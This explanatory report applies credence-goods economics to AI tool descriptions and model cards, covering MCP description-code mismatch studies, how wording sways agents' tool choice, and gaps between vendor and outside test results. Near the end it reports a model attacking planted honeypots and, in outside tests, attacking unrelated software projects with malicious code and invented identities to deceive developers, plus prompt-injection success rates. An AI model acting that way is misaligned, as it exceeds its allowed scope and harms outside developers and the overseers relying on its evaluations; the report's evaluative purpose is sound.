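# Unverifiable Claims in AI Tool Descriptions and Model Cards: Verification, Liability, Reputation and Certification

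## Search, experience and credence claims

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs, medical treatment and organic food are the standard examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, and economists have since studied when sellers cheat and what stops them. Much of what companies and programmers publish about their AI products is similarly hard to check. A software maker may state that its tool keeps no record of what users send, and a company that trains AI models may state that its latest one rarely gives dangerous advice. People choose products partly on such statements, but few could ever find out whether they are true. The possible remedies are the same as in other credence markets: inspecting or testing the product (verification), making the seller pay for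 failures and falsehoods (liability), letting ratings and repeat business reward honest sellers (reputation), and hiring an outside party to check (certification).

### What a user can check about a weather tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works through a task in several steps and acts by calling other software. Each piece of software it can call is a tool, such as one that looks up train times or sends email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which servers, programs that anyone may write and run, offer tools to AI applications. Its developers compare it to a USB-C port because any application that supports the standard can connect to any server that does.

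Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup tool named get_weather. It has a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input format with a single field for a city name or zip code. The agent's model reads these lines alongside those of every other tool on offer, picks the tool that seems to fit the request and fills in the field. The tool returns a short text with the weather in New York (72°F, partly cloudy), but the model never sees the code that produced it.

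That code may also do other things. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that fetches the forecast but also saves the city to a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm, since a history of past cities helps with later recommendations. But the description mentions only the weather, so the user assumes the tool just looks up the forecast.

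The user can check only part of that description. Before calling the tool, they can see from the input format that it accepts a city name. They can check whether the temperature is right by calling the tool once and looking at a thermometer. But they cannot check at any stage that the tool does nothing else with the query, because it would return 72°F whether or not it had also saved a copy of the question to a database.

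Economists distinguish search, experience and credence goods. Phillip Nelson separated the first two in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in 1973. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before they pay; *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as the example. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it, and they cannot judge a credence good even then. A single product usually has features of all three kinds, so *On the Economics of Labels* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2014) sorts a product's attributes instead of whole products. A bottle of wine, for example, has a price (search), a taste (experience) and a history of pesticide use (credence). For AI products, it makes sense to go further and sort the seller's individual claims.

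In an experiment with adult consumers, Ford, Smith and Swasy (1990), in *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims*, found that subjects distrusted experience claims more than search claims, as Nelson had predicted, but were no more sceptical of credence claims than of experience claims. This single experiment tested people reading advertisements, and its result may not carry over to software developers, let alone to language models reading tool descriptions. If it does, sellers meet no more scepticism for credence claims than for experience claims, even though false credence claims are harder to discover. Rubin (2008), in *Regulation of Information and Advertising*, argues from the economics of information that deception is most likely and most harmful for credence goods, and that regulation, if it is useful anywhere, is most useful there.

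### Two meanings of "credence"

Economists use the word "credence" for two different problems. One arises when a customer buys the diagnosis and the repair from the same person. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. The mechanic fits a new cooler, although a new gasket would have fixed the leak. The driver can see that the leak has stopped, but not that the cheaper repair would have stopped it too. The customer can judge whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

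A shopper buying organic food, by contrast, needs no diagnosis, because she already knows she wants tomatoes grown without certain pesticides. But she cannot tell by looking at the tomatoes or eating them whether she got what she paid for. Dulleck et al. give dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity as further examples. In *Saints and Markets*, Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) model a characteristic of this sort, which stays unknown to the consumer before and after consumption.

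The distinction determines which remedies can work. A legal rule that makes the mechanic answerable for a working car helps the driver with a leak, which is visible, but not with an unnecessary cooler. A grocer's promise to refund any dissatisfied customer doesn't protect the organic shopper, because sprayed tomatoes give her no reason to complain. Making the supply visible would solve the problem for the shopper, who could watch the tomatoes grow, but not for the driver, who could watch the whole repair and still not know whether the car needed it.

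Both problems occur with AI. A coding agent that fixes a bug and bills for hours of computation is like the mechanic, because the customer can see that the program now runs but has little idea whether a tenth of the computation would have been enough. The weather tool with the hidden history is like the sprayed tomatoes. Dulleck and colleagues state that they use the car-repair definition, so their findings about liability, and those of others in that tradition, apply fairly directly to the coding agent. They apply much less directly to a promise about data handling, where the buyer has no visible failure to take to court.

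Research on food labels has the opposite gap. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, points out that this research deals almost entirely with whether shoppers get what the label states, and assumes they know what they need. A certificate for an AI tool would have the same limit. An auditor might confirm that a tool deletes all queries after 30 days, but a hospital would still have to work out whether 30 days is short enough.

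### Who the buyer is

At a garage, the driver chooses the mechanic, pays the bill and suffers if the brakes fail. AI products often split these roles. The agent's model chooses a weather tool based on its description, and the developer or company that runs the agent pays for it. The user who asks about the weather in New York has their travel plans recorded in someone's usage history, and may not know that the tool exists.

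The model sees the tool's description and its answer, the developer sees bills and perhaps logs, and the user sees the final reply. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, applications should show users which tools are available, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and display what the agent is about to send. A careful user would therefore see that "New York" is about to be sent to the weather server, but nothing on the screen would show what the server then does with it. Here, "the buyer" means whichever of the three is relying on the claim in question, though someone else may be the one who gets hurt.

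Developers are also buyers of models, because most of them rent the one that drives their agent. They use a model API, an interface that lets their program send text to a model on the provider's computers and receive text back, usually at a price per token (a word or a piece of one). Much of what they know about the model beforehand comes from its model card, a document in which the model's maker describes its intended use, test results, limits and safety. Long versions are called system cards. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classes model rental as a credence-goods market and warns that the market increasingly consists of small providers, who have less reputation to lose than the large ones.

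### Five kinds of AI claim

Claims in tool descriptions and model cards, and the claims implied by a provider's bill, fall into five types.

| Type of claim | Example | What an ordinary buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interface claim (search) | The tool takes a city name or a zip code | Read the input format before use |
| Checkable output claim (experience) | The tool returns the current temperature | Compare the answer with a thermometer |
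| Need claim (credence) | The question called for the provider's most expensive model | Little, without running the same question on a cheaper one |
| Hidden-property claim (credence) | The tool keeps no record of queries | Nothing that the output would reveal |
| Rate claim (credence) | The model states a wrong drug dose less than once in 1,000 answers | Check thousands of answers one by one |

Software can check interface claims without human help. Under MCP, a tool may declare the format of its results. If it does, the server must follow that format, and the receiving application should check each result against it. The specification's second weather tool, for example, returns a temperature in Celsius, a description of conditions and a humidity percentage. The check can confirm that the temperature is a number but not that it is correct, so a claim that the tool's readings are accurate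 is an experience claim.

A buyer can verify an experience claim only if they can recognise a good answer. Anyone can do that for an answer about the temperature, and most programmers can do it for a short piece of code. But a layperson who asks for a summary of a tax ruling may act on it for years without learning that it was wrong. For that person, "accurate legal summaries" is in effect a credence claim, though a tax lawyer could test it in an afternoon.

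A need claim can be implicit. A bill for 50,000 tokens of work implies that the task needed that much work, just as a garage bill for a new cooler implies that the old one was beyond saving. Tool makers can also put need claims in the description, for example by writing that an agent should always consult their tool before answering any question about travel. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with folk advice for car owners to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that a replacement took place, and a customer who knows engines can also see whether the part was worn out. An agent's log is similar evidence. It can show that the agent ran forty searches, but it takes someone who knows the job to judge whether five would have been enough.

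Hidden-property claims cover data handling, side effects, training data and the identity of the model that answered. Some can be only partly checked, which can be misleading. For a server that holds a user's shopping basket, the MCP specification recommends including the retention policy in the tool description, and suggests the wording "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". A tester can wait a day and confirm that the basket no longer opens, but cannot confirm that its contents have been deleted from the server's disk.

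MCP's maintainers arrived at much the same distinction from the engineering side. The standard lets a tool carry annotations, which are short machine-readable statements about its own behaviour, such as that it is read-only. When annotations were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked what use an application could make of such a flag knowing that it might be false. As a compromise, the standard calls every annotation a hint and requires applications to distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust. The maintainers explained the consequences in March on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A display title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is an ugly name on a screen. The read-only flag is meant to help an application decide whether it can skip asking the user for permission, but it is useless for that purpose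 if the server is untrusted, because the server's operator can set the flag and delete the files anyway.

Rate claims are hard to verify for a different reason. A user may be able to check each answer, but failures are too rare for a small sample to reveal their rate. Suppose a model card gives an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and a user checks 100 answers and finds no errors. If the stated rate is true and errors occur independently, the chance of this result is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Finding no errors is therefore weak evidence for the stated rate. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error at that rate, the user would have to check about 3,000 answers, and would have to recognise the error on seeing it.

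### The same claim for a different buyer

That calculation changes for a company that processes a million queries a week and can pay staff to check a sample. To that company, a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 is close to an ordinary experience claim. Whether something is a credence claim therefore depends on the buyer's skills and budget. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways besides knowledge, so surgeons exploiting ignorance may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with sellers treating informed customers differently.

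Whether a consumer can verify a claim depends on cost as well as skill. Bonroy and Constantatos define credence attributes to include those that nobody can verify and those that would cost more to check than any single consumer can afford. Most claims about tools' hidden properties belong in the second group. Neither the agent nor the traveller can see the weather tool's usage history, but a programmer with the source code might find the line that writes it in a few minutes. It would make no sense for every traveller to hire that programmer, but one audit on behalf of all of them could be cheap per head, provided that somebody organises and pays for it and the travellers have grounds to believe the result.

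Having a tool's code is not always enough to verify claims about it. Many tools run on their operator's own computers, and the operator can publish one version and run another. An auditor then needs access to the running system, or some technical proof of what is running there. Claims about training data can be even harder to verify, since the evidence may be in records that only the developer has.

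Shi and colleagues, who found mismatched descriptions in about a tenth of the tools they examined, allow for several causes. A developer may lie to make a tool look safer or more capable than it is, describe it carelessly, or change the code without updating a description that was accurate. The buyer cannot tell these cases apart from the output, and the traveller's query ends up in the database in all of them. But they call for different treatment, because a penalty for fraud deters lying and does little about a description that has become outdated. Only a new check after the code changes is likely to catch that.

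## What tool descriptions promise and what the code does

Before an agent can use any tool, the application that runs the agent asks each connected server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, all written by the server's developer. *DADL* (2026), which proposes a new language for describing tools, points out that MCP standardises this exchange but leaves the content of the list to the server.

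Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, trace what happens when a user asks for Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025. The application gives the model the question and the list of tools. The model picks the get_financial_statement tool and fills in Apple's ticker symbol and the type of statement, and the application sends the call to the server. Code on the server fetches the figures, and the model uses them to write an answer. The protocol never compares the server's code with the tool's description.

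### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues call a mismatch like the weather tool's a description-code inconsistency. Their definition separates a tool's functionality (Φ) from its effects on its surroundings (Ψ), such as files it changes or data it sends elsewhere. Each has a claimed version, which a reader would infer from the name, description and input format, and an actual version, which the code produces. A tool is inconsistent if

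Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The first condition holds when the tool does more, less or something other than its description states. The second holds when the code has at least one effect that the description leaves out. A description that mentions data collection the code never carries out is still consistent, because the second condition covers only effects missing from the description.

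The definition yields seven subtypes, four for functionality and three for side effects. Shi and colleagues illustrate all of them with variations on one file-finding tool. The last column below applies the distinction between experience and credence claims, which is not part of their taxonomy.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well | Cloud files among the results |
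| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | A missing file, if the user knows it exists |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the file | The loss of the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches by name | What the tool does, after one use |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first | Perhaps a slow computer |
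| State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every account on the machine, then searches | Nothing in the results |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server | Nothing in the results |

Overclaiming can be hard to notice. A tool that claims to search the cloud but doesn't will return the same empty list as one that searched and found nothing, so a user who isn't sure the file exists learns nothing from the result.

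Agents may also miss errors that a careful person would catch. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool, a code executor and a second language model to consult, and swapped the correct results for plausible wrong ones. On average, the agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68% of the time with web search. The wrong results often replaced answers the models had got right without any tool. A claim a buyer could check by using the product may therefore go unchecked when the user is an agent.

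### Checking 19,200 tools

Reading thousands of programs by hand would take too long, so Shi and colleagues built an automated checker that analyzes a tool's source code without running it. The checker first finds where the developer registers the tool and extracts the description. It then collects the tool's main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and lists any sensitive operations in them, such as network requests or changes to files.

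Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the collected code. A model asked to confirm that a description fits tends to overlook problems, while one asked to find problems tends to invent them. The checker therefore prompts the model both ways and accepts the answers if they agree, down to the subtype. If they differ, the checker uses a third prompt to give the model both sets of reasons and ask for a verdict that disregards trivial complaints.

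To test this design, two of the researchers independently labelled 400 real tools, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Of the 197 tools labelled inconsistent, the confirming prompt alone caught only 47%. The fault-finding prompt caught them all, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure caught 192, wrongly flagged eight others, and needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools. In a separate test on artificial examples, it was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it recognised 26 of 40.

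Shi and colleagues then applied the checker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93%. The checker could not assess 2,170 tools because they had no description, and the flagged tools make up 11.2% of the remaining 17,030. They came from 775 servers, or 35% of the servers studied.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. All four kinds of mismatched functionality together made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. These two groups do not separate the problems a user can discover from those a user cannot. One tool was described as a weather forecaster, but its code looked up exchange rates, which anyone would notice. Another was described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues count that as both overclaiming and data leakage, and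 the converted text would look the same wherever the conversion took place.

The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools were 8.27% of the total but held 60.3% of the cases, while 427 servers had just one case each. Checks on the worst servers would therefore find a large part of the problem. Servers also tended to repeat the same mistake. Where a server had several inconsistent tools, 66% of them belonged to its most frequent subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers reuse templates and habits across their tools. Part of the 66% is simple arithmetic, though, because in a server with two cases the most frequent subtype always covers at least half.

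### What the hand-checked errors imply

The share of inconsistent tools is probably higher than the share the checker flagged. Shi and colleagues hand-checked 400 tools, drawing 200 from those the checker had flagged and 200 from those it had passed. They found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 misses in the second. The paper doesn't extend these error rates to the full collection, so the following estimate is this report's calculation from the paper's figures.

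About 1,831 of the 1,907 flagged tools (96%) should actually be inconsistent. The checker passed the other 15,123 tools, and if it was wrong about 2.5% of them, it missed about 378. That makes roughly 2,209 inconsistent tools, or 13% of the 17,030 assessed. The checker would have found 83% of the inconsistent tools.

Shi and colleagues report that the checker found 97.46% of inconsistencies, which is correct for their sample of 400 but not for the whole collection. The sample had equal numbers of passed and flagged tools, but passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one in the collection, so a small error rate among passed tools produces many more misses there.

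Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Across that range, about 11% to 16% of tools would be inconsistent, and the checker would have found about 68% to 94% of them.

All these figures describe Python servers with readable source code. Python accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers, and developers who use other languages may have different habits. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that even when the operator runs the published code, that code doesn't show how a particular deployment is configured or which access controls it enforces. Finding that out requires testing the running service. The percentages are also shares of tools, not of calls. Agents would encounter false descriptions less than one time in ten if they mostly use a few well-maintained tools, and more often if the worst tools are popular.

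The figures also don't show how many of the mismatches are deliberate. Shi and colleagues think many overclaiming descriptions advertise features that the developer planned but never added.

### Misleading, vague and incomplete descriptions

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found substantial mismatches in about 13% of 10,240 servers. This is similar to the estimate above, but mostly by coincidence. Li, Ma and colleagues counted servers, and Shi and colleagues' figure for servers is 35%. Li, Ma and colleagues also compared the code with each project's documentation files, not only with the text that the model reads. They excluded overclaiming because they were looking for concealed functions. In one case, the documentation for a server that connects agents to a trading service left out the functions for placing and cancelling orders. When Shi and colleagues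 rebuilt this method and ran it on their own 197 inconsistent tools, it caught 90.

Li, Ma and colleagues also recorded how many stars each project had on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found severe mismatches in 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars and about 1% of those with at least 100. With moderate mismatches included, the rates were nearly equal, at 13.6% and 12.6%. Popularity seems to be a useful guide only to severe mismatches.

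Outright false tool descriptions are less common than poorly written ones. Hasan and colleagues scored 856 descriptions from 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of them and an unclear purpose in 56%. Servers that companies such as GitHub and PayPal maintain for their own products had these problems too. In one of the study's examples, the description of a tool for looking up share prices mentioned a start and an end date but gave no fields or format for them, so a model requested several years of data when the task required only one month.

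When Hasan and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps in these descriptions, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But the agents did worse in about one case in six. They also took 67% more steps, so a fuller description can raise the buyer's bill even when it is truthful.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 10,831 servers, reports 3,449 cases in which the description gave a wrong meaning for an input, 572 in which it claimed behaviour that the code lacked, and 931 in which it omitted behaviour that the code had. Omissions outnumber overclaims here, whereas Shi and colleagues' results suggested that overclaiming was the leading fault. Because the two studies classify faults differently and both used a language model to sort the cases, it is safer to conclude that both faults are common than to rank them.

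### How wording changes which tool gets chosen

A provider gains from misdescribing a tool only if the description affects how often agents choose it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026). They gave five models lists of two, three or five tools that did the same job and recorded which one each model called. The five jobs were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, reporting an issue on GitHub and proposing a code change on GitHub. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum.

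In the main experiments, the tools on a list differed in one field only: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input format. Because models often favour whatever comes first, Li, Qiao and Gao also rotated the order. They then separated the two influences with a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing the tool in position i is

exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j).

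Here x_i is 1 if the tool has the version of the field under test and 0 if it has the alternative. β measures the effect of that version on the choice, and γ_i measures the effect of the tool's position. Raising β by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the tool over a rival by about 2.7.

The input format had the largest effect, which is surprising because it mainly tells the model how to call a tool it has already chosen. With three tools on the list, the median effect among the statistically clear results was a β of 3.82, which multiplies the odds by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, a factor of about 4. Models tended to choose tools with separate fields, such as one for the owner of a software project and one for its name, over tools that took all the input in a single bundle. When the task was to report an issue on GitHub, all five models chose a tool with separate fields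 at least 93% of the time.

Small wording changes in the input format also affected how often a tool was chosen. Renaming the email addressee field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share in a two-way choice to 1–10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. Li, Qiao and Gao suggest that "recipient_id" reads like an account number, which the request did not supply. The drop largely disappeared when both tools had a short note explaining the field.

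Descriptions had a smaller but fairly consistent effect. A version that explained the inputs, and for some jobs the output, clearly raised a tool's chance of being chosen in 21 of 30 combinations of job and model, and clearly lowered it in none. But in the email task, three models favoured the fuller description when only a minority of the listed tools had one. When most had one, the advantage disappeared, and Gemini favoured the shorter version. A seller who improves a description may therefore gain calls at first, then lose the advantage once competitors copy the change.

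A tool's position in the list often mattered more than its wording. When two tools for placing an order differed only in the server's name or the tool's name, every model picked the one listed first at least 92% of the time. Claude did the same when only the descriptions differed. When the tools differed in all four fields, position mattered less than input format in the four models with precise estimates. A seller can rewrite a description more easily than it can control where someone else's application lists its tool.

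Other experiments also found large effects of wording. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that editing the description alone could raise a tool's use more than tenfold. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model choose among tools with the same function and random names. It chose the tool whose description followed their quality standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. They tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model, so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

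### What an overclaim earns

If a tool's share of choices rises from 20% to 72%, a seller who charges per call would earn 3.6 times as much from the same requests, for a few minutes of editing. Honest sellers can gain as much, since Wang and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the code. The incentive to overclaim is therefore the extra money a false description earns compared with a true, well-written one.

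In one test, Li, Qiao and Gao offered models two email tools that were identical except that one had an extra field for copying in a second person (cc). When the request didn't mention a copy, models chose the tool with the cc field between 45% and 63% of the time. When the request asked for one, all five models chose it in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The researchers never ran the tools, so a seller could have added the field without writing any code to send the copy, and the models would have chosen the tool just as often.

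In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that a description written to be accurate raised a tool's selection rate by 8.8 percentage points over one with poor accuracy. Their model had no access to the code, so it could not check whether a description was true. It was presumably responding to precise wording about inputs and limits, and a false description can be just as precise. So when nobody checks, a seller can claim a feature it hasn't built and win the requests that call for it.

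These experiments measure only the first choice. Wang and colleagues started a new session for each query, so the model could not remember how a tool had performed. In practice, someone may complain that the copied email never arrived, and the developer may remove the tool or leave a bad rating. A tool that visibly fails could therefore lose much of the use that its overclaim first attracted. The PDF converter that secretly uploads files does not visibly fail, so its seller could keep the gain for as long as nobody inspects the code. The size of that gain is unknown, because none of these experiments tested whether a promise of privacy or safety makes a model more likely to choose a tool.

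## What model cards claim and what a buyer can test

Most tool descriptions are a line or two long, while a model card can run to hundreds of pages. But the company selling the model writes the card, and a buyer can check only some of the claims in it.

### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a document of one or two pages. At the time, developers released trained models with little information on how well they worked or for whom. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later helped show that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Customers could not have learned this from the documentation. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets with test results under stated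 conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something similar for models.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It calls for results broken down by group, so that a buyer can see whether a smile detector, for example, works as well on older women as on younger men. It calls for less detail about training data, which developers may be unable to describe in full, and does not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

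Leading developers now write far longer cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 cards, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger thezvi. Cards have grown partly because Astra writes code, browses the web and answers medical questions, and can fail differently at each, whereas a smile detector does only one thing. Much of a system card now also deals with whether people can misuse the model and whether it stays within its instructions.

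Training data still gets little space in model cards. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers it in one sentence, which states that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

### One card, sorted by type of claim

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month. In November it released a newer model with its own card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Astra card contains all five types of claim, some only by implication.

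| Type of claim | Statement in the Astra card | What a customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Interface claim (search) | The model accepts images along with text (implied by the image tests) | Look at the input options before paying |
| Checkable output claim (experience) | The model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to hide the fact that its search tool is unavailable | Switch off search in both models and compare their answers |
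| Need claim (credence) | Customers would benefit from moving up from GPT-5.6 Sol (implied by the comparisons) | Run their own tasks on both models, if they can judge the results |
| Hidden-property claim (credence) | OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers' copies of the model for misbehaviour | Nothing that the output would reveal |
| Rate claim (credence) | In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times | Review tens of thousands of comparable tasks |

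Most of the card consists of rate claims, and some of them depend on hidden-property claims. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut to an answer on a neighbouring system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test. If it had, Astra's result might mean only that the model had learned to avoid this trap. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI's statement about training to interpret the result, because only OpenAI can confirm it.

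Other figures are easier to check. HealthBench, a set of medical questions with scoring rules, is public, so anyone with access to the model and some money can run it. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. An outside laboratory could have found that error by repeating the test, but not a similar error in the coding simulation, because OpenAI built that from its own employees' work.

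### What studies of documentation measure

Researchers have mostly studied whether developers publish cards and which topics they cover. Many of these studies use Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that having a card had a moderate effect on a model's downloads, which gives developers a commercial reason to write one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site.

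Many of these cards contain little. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, looked for the cards of 1,000 popular models and found 993, but only 231 were in English and had at least 1,000 words besides code. Chae and colleagues found safety fields in 75.2% of their sample, but developers often filled them with disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. A buyer cannot check a statement like that, because no result would contradict it.

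Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and permitted uses. They measured coverage by counting keywords, a crude method because a card that mentions bias in passing counts the same as one with a page of bias results. Still, the finding suggests that once everyone has a card, developers gain few extra users by adding such detail.

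Comparing cards also takes a lot of work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered technical topics such as the model's design, while about 65% covered safety tests, often superficially.

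The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators, from training data to how people use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the index added four companies it had not scored before and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised its standards for several indicators. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

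A company's score also depends heavily on what the researchers ask. xAI tied for last place in the transparency index but was among the best performers in Mamirov and colleagues' ranking, with about 80%. Both results can be right, because Mamirov and colleagues give safety tests and severe risks 45% of the total weight, while the index also has many questions about data, computing power and the model's effect on the economy.

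Neither score measures whether the documentation is true. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out, which cost under $3 in total for 50 models. A developer would earn full marks for a wrong figure described in enough detail. OpenAI, for instance, would have earned the same credit for its HealthBench scores before and after the correction.

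Toma and colleagues built a program that writes model cards from a model's files and any accompanying research paper. They judged 26 of 48 generated cards entirely correct, but their standard was whether the text matched those sources, which they could check without running the model.

The transparency index includes some indicators that make checking easier, such as whether a company publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail to repeat them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may do well on questions it saw in training and worse on new ones, so an accurately reported score can still mislead a buyer.

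### When outside testers get a different number

On its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and goals. ARC Prize, which built the test, ran the model in two ways, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 99.9% for one and 62.7% for the other.

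The two setups used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. At the same "high" effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features.

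OpenAI's figure was therefore correct for one way of running the model. The higher number is more relevant to a developer who builds an agent around OpenAI's memory features, and the lower one to a developer who wants to switch between companies' models through a common interface. ARC Prize argues that using a common interface is also the fairer way to compare models.

ARC Prize's results also show how hard it is to judge a need claim. With OpenAI's features, the whole test cost $21,298 at low effort and $17,332 at maximum effort, with nearly the same scores (98.0% and 98.6%), so a customer who chose low effort to save money would have paid more.

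Outside results also differ from OpenAI's on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. The number of attempts explains part of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap is probably due to the choice of attacks, since Gray Swan used 1,810 that it had selected from its own competitions.

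The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested behaviour closer to the honeypot case. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. Its methods included writing malicious code for a project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. OpenAI had found no attacks in its own test, but that test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI warned that it provided limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI published both results in the same card.

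### Why a low failure rate is hard to confirm

The calculation that gave 3,000 answers for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 works for any rate. If a customer finds no failures in n outputs, and failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of that result drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

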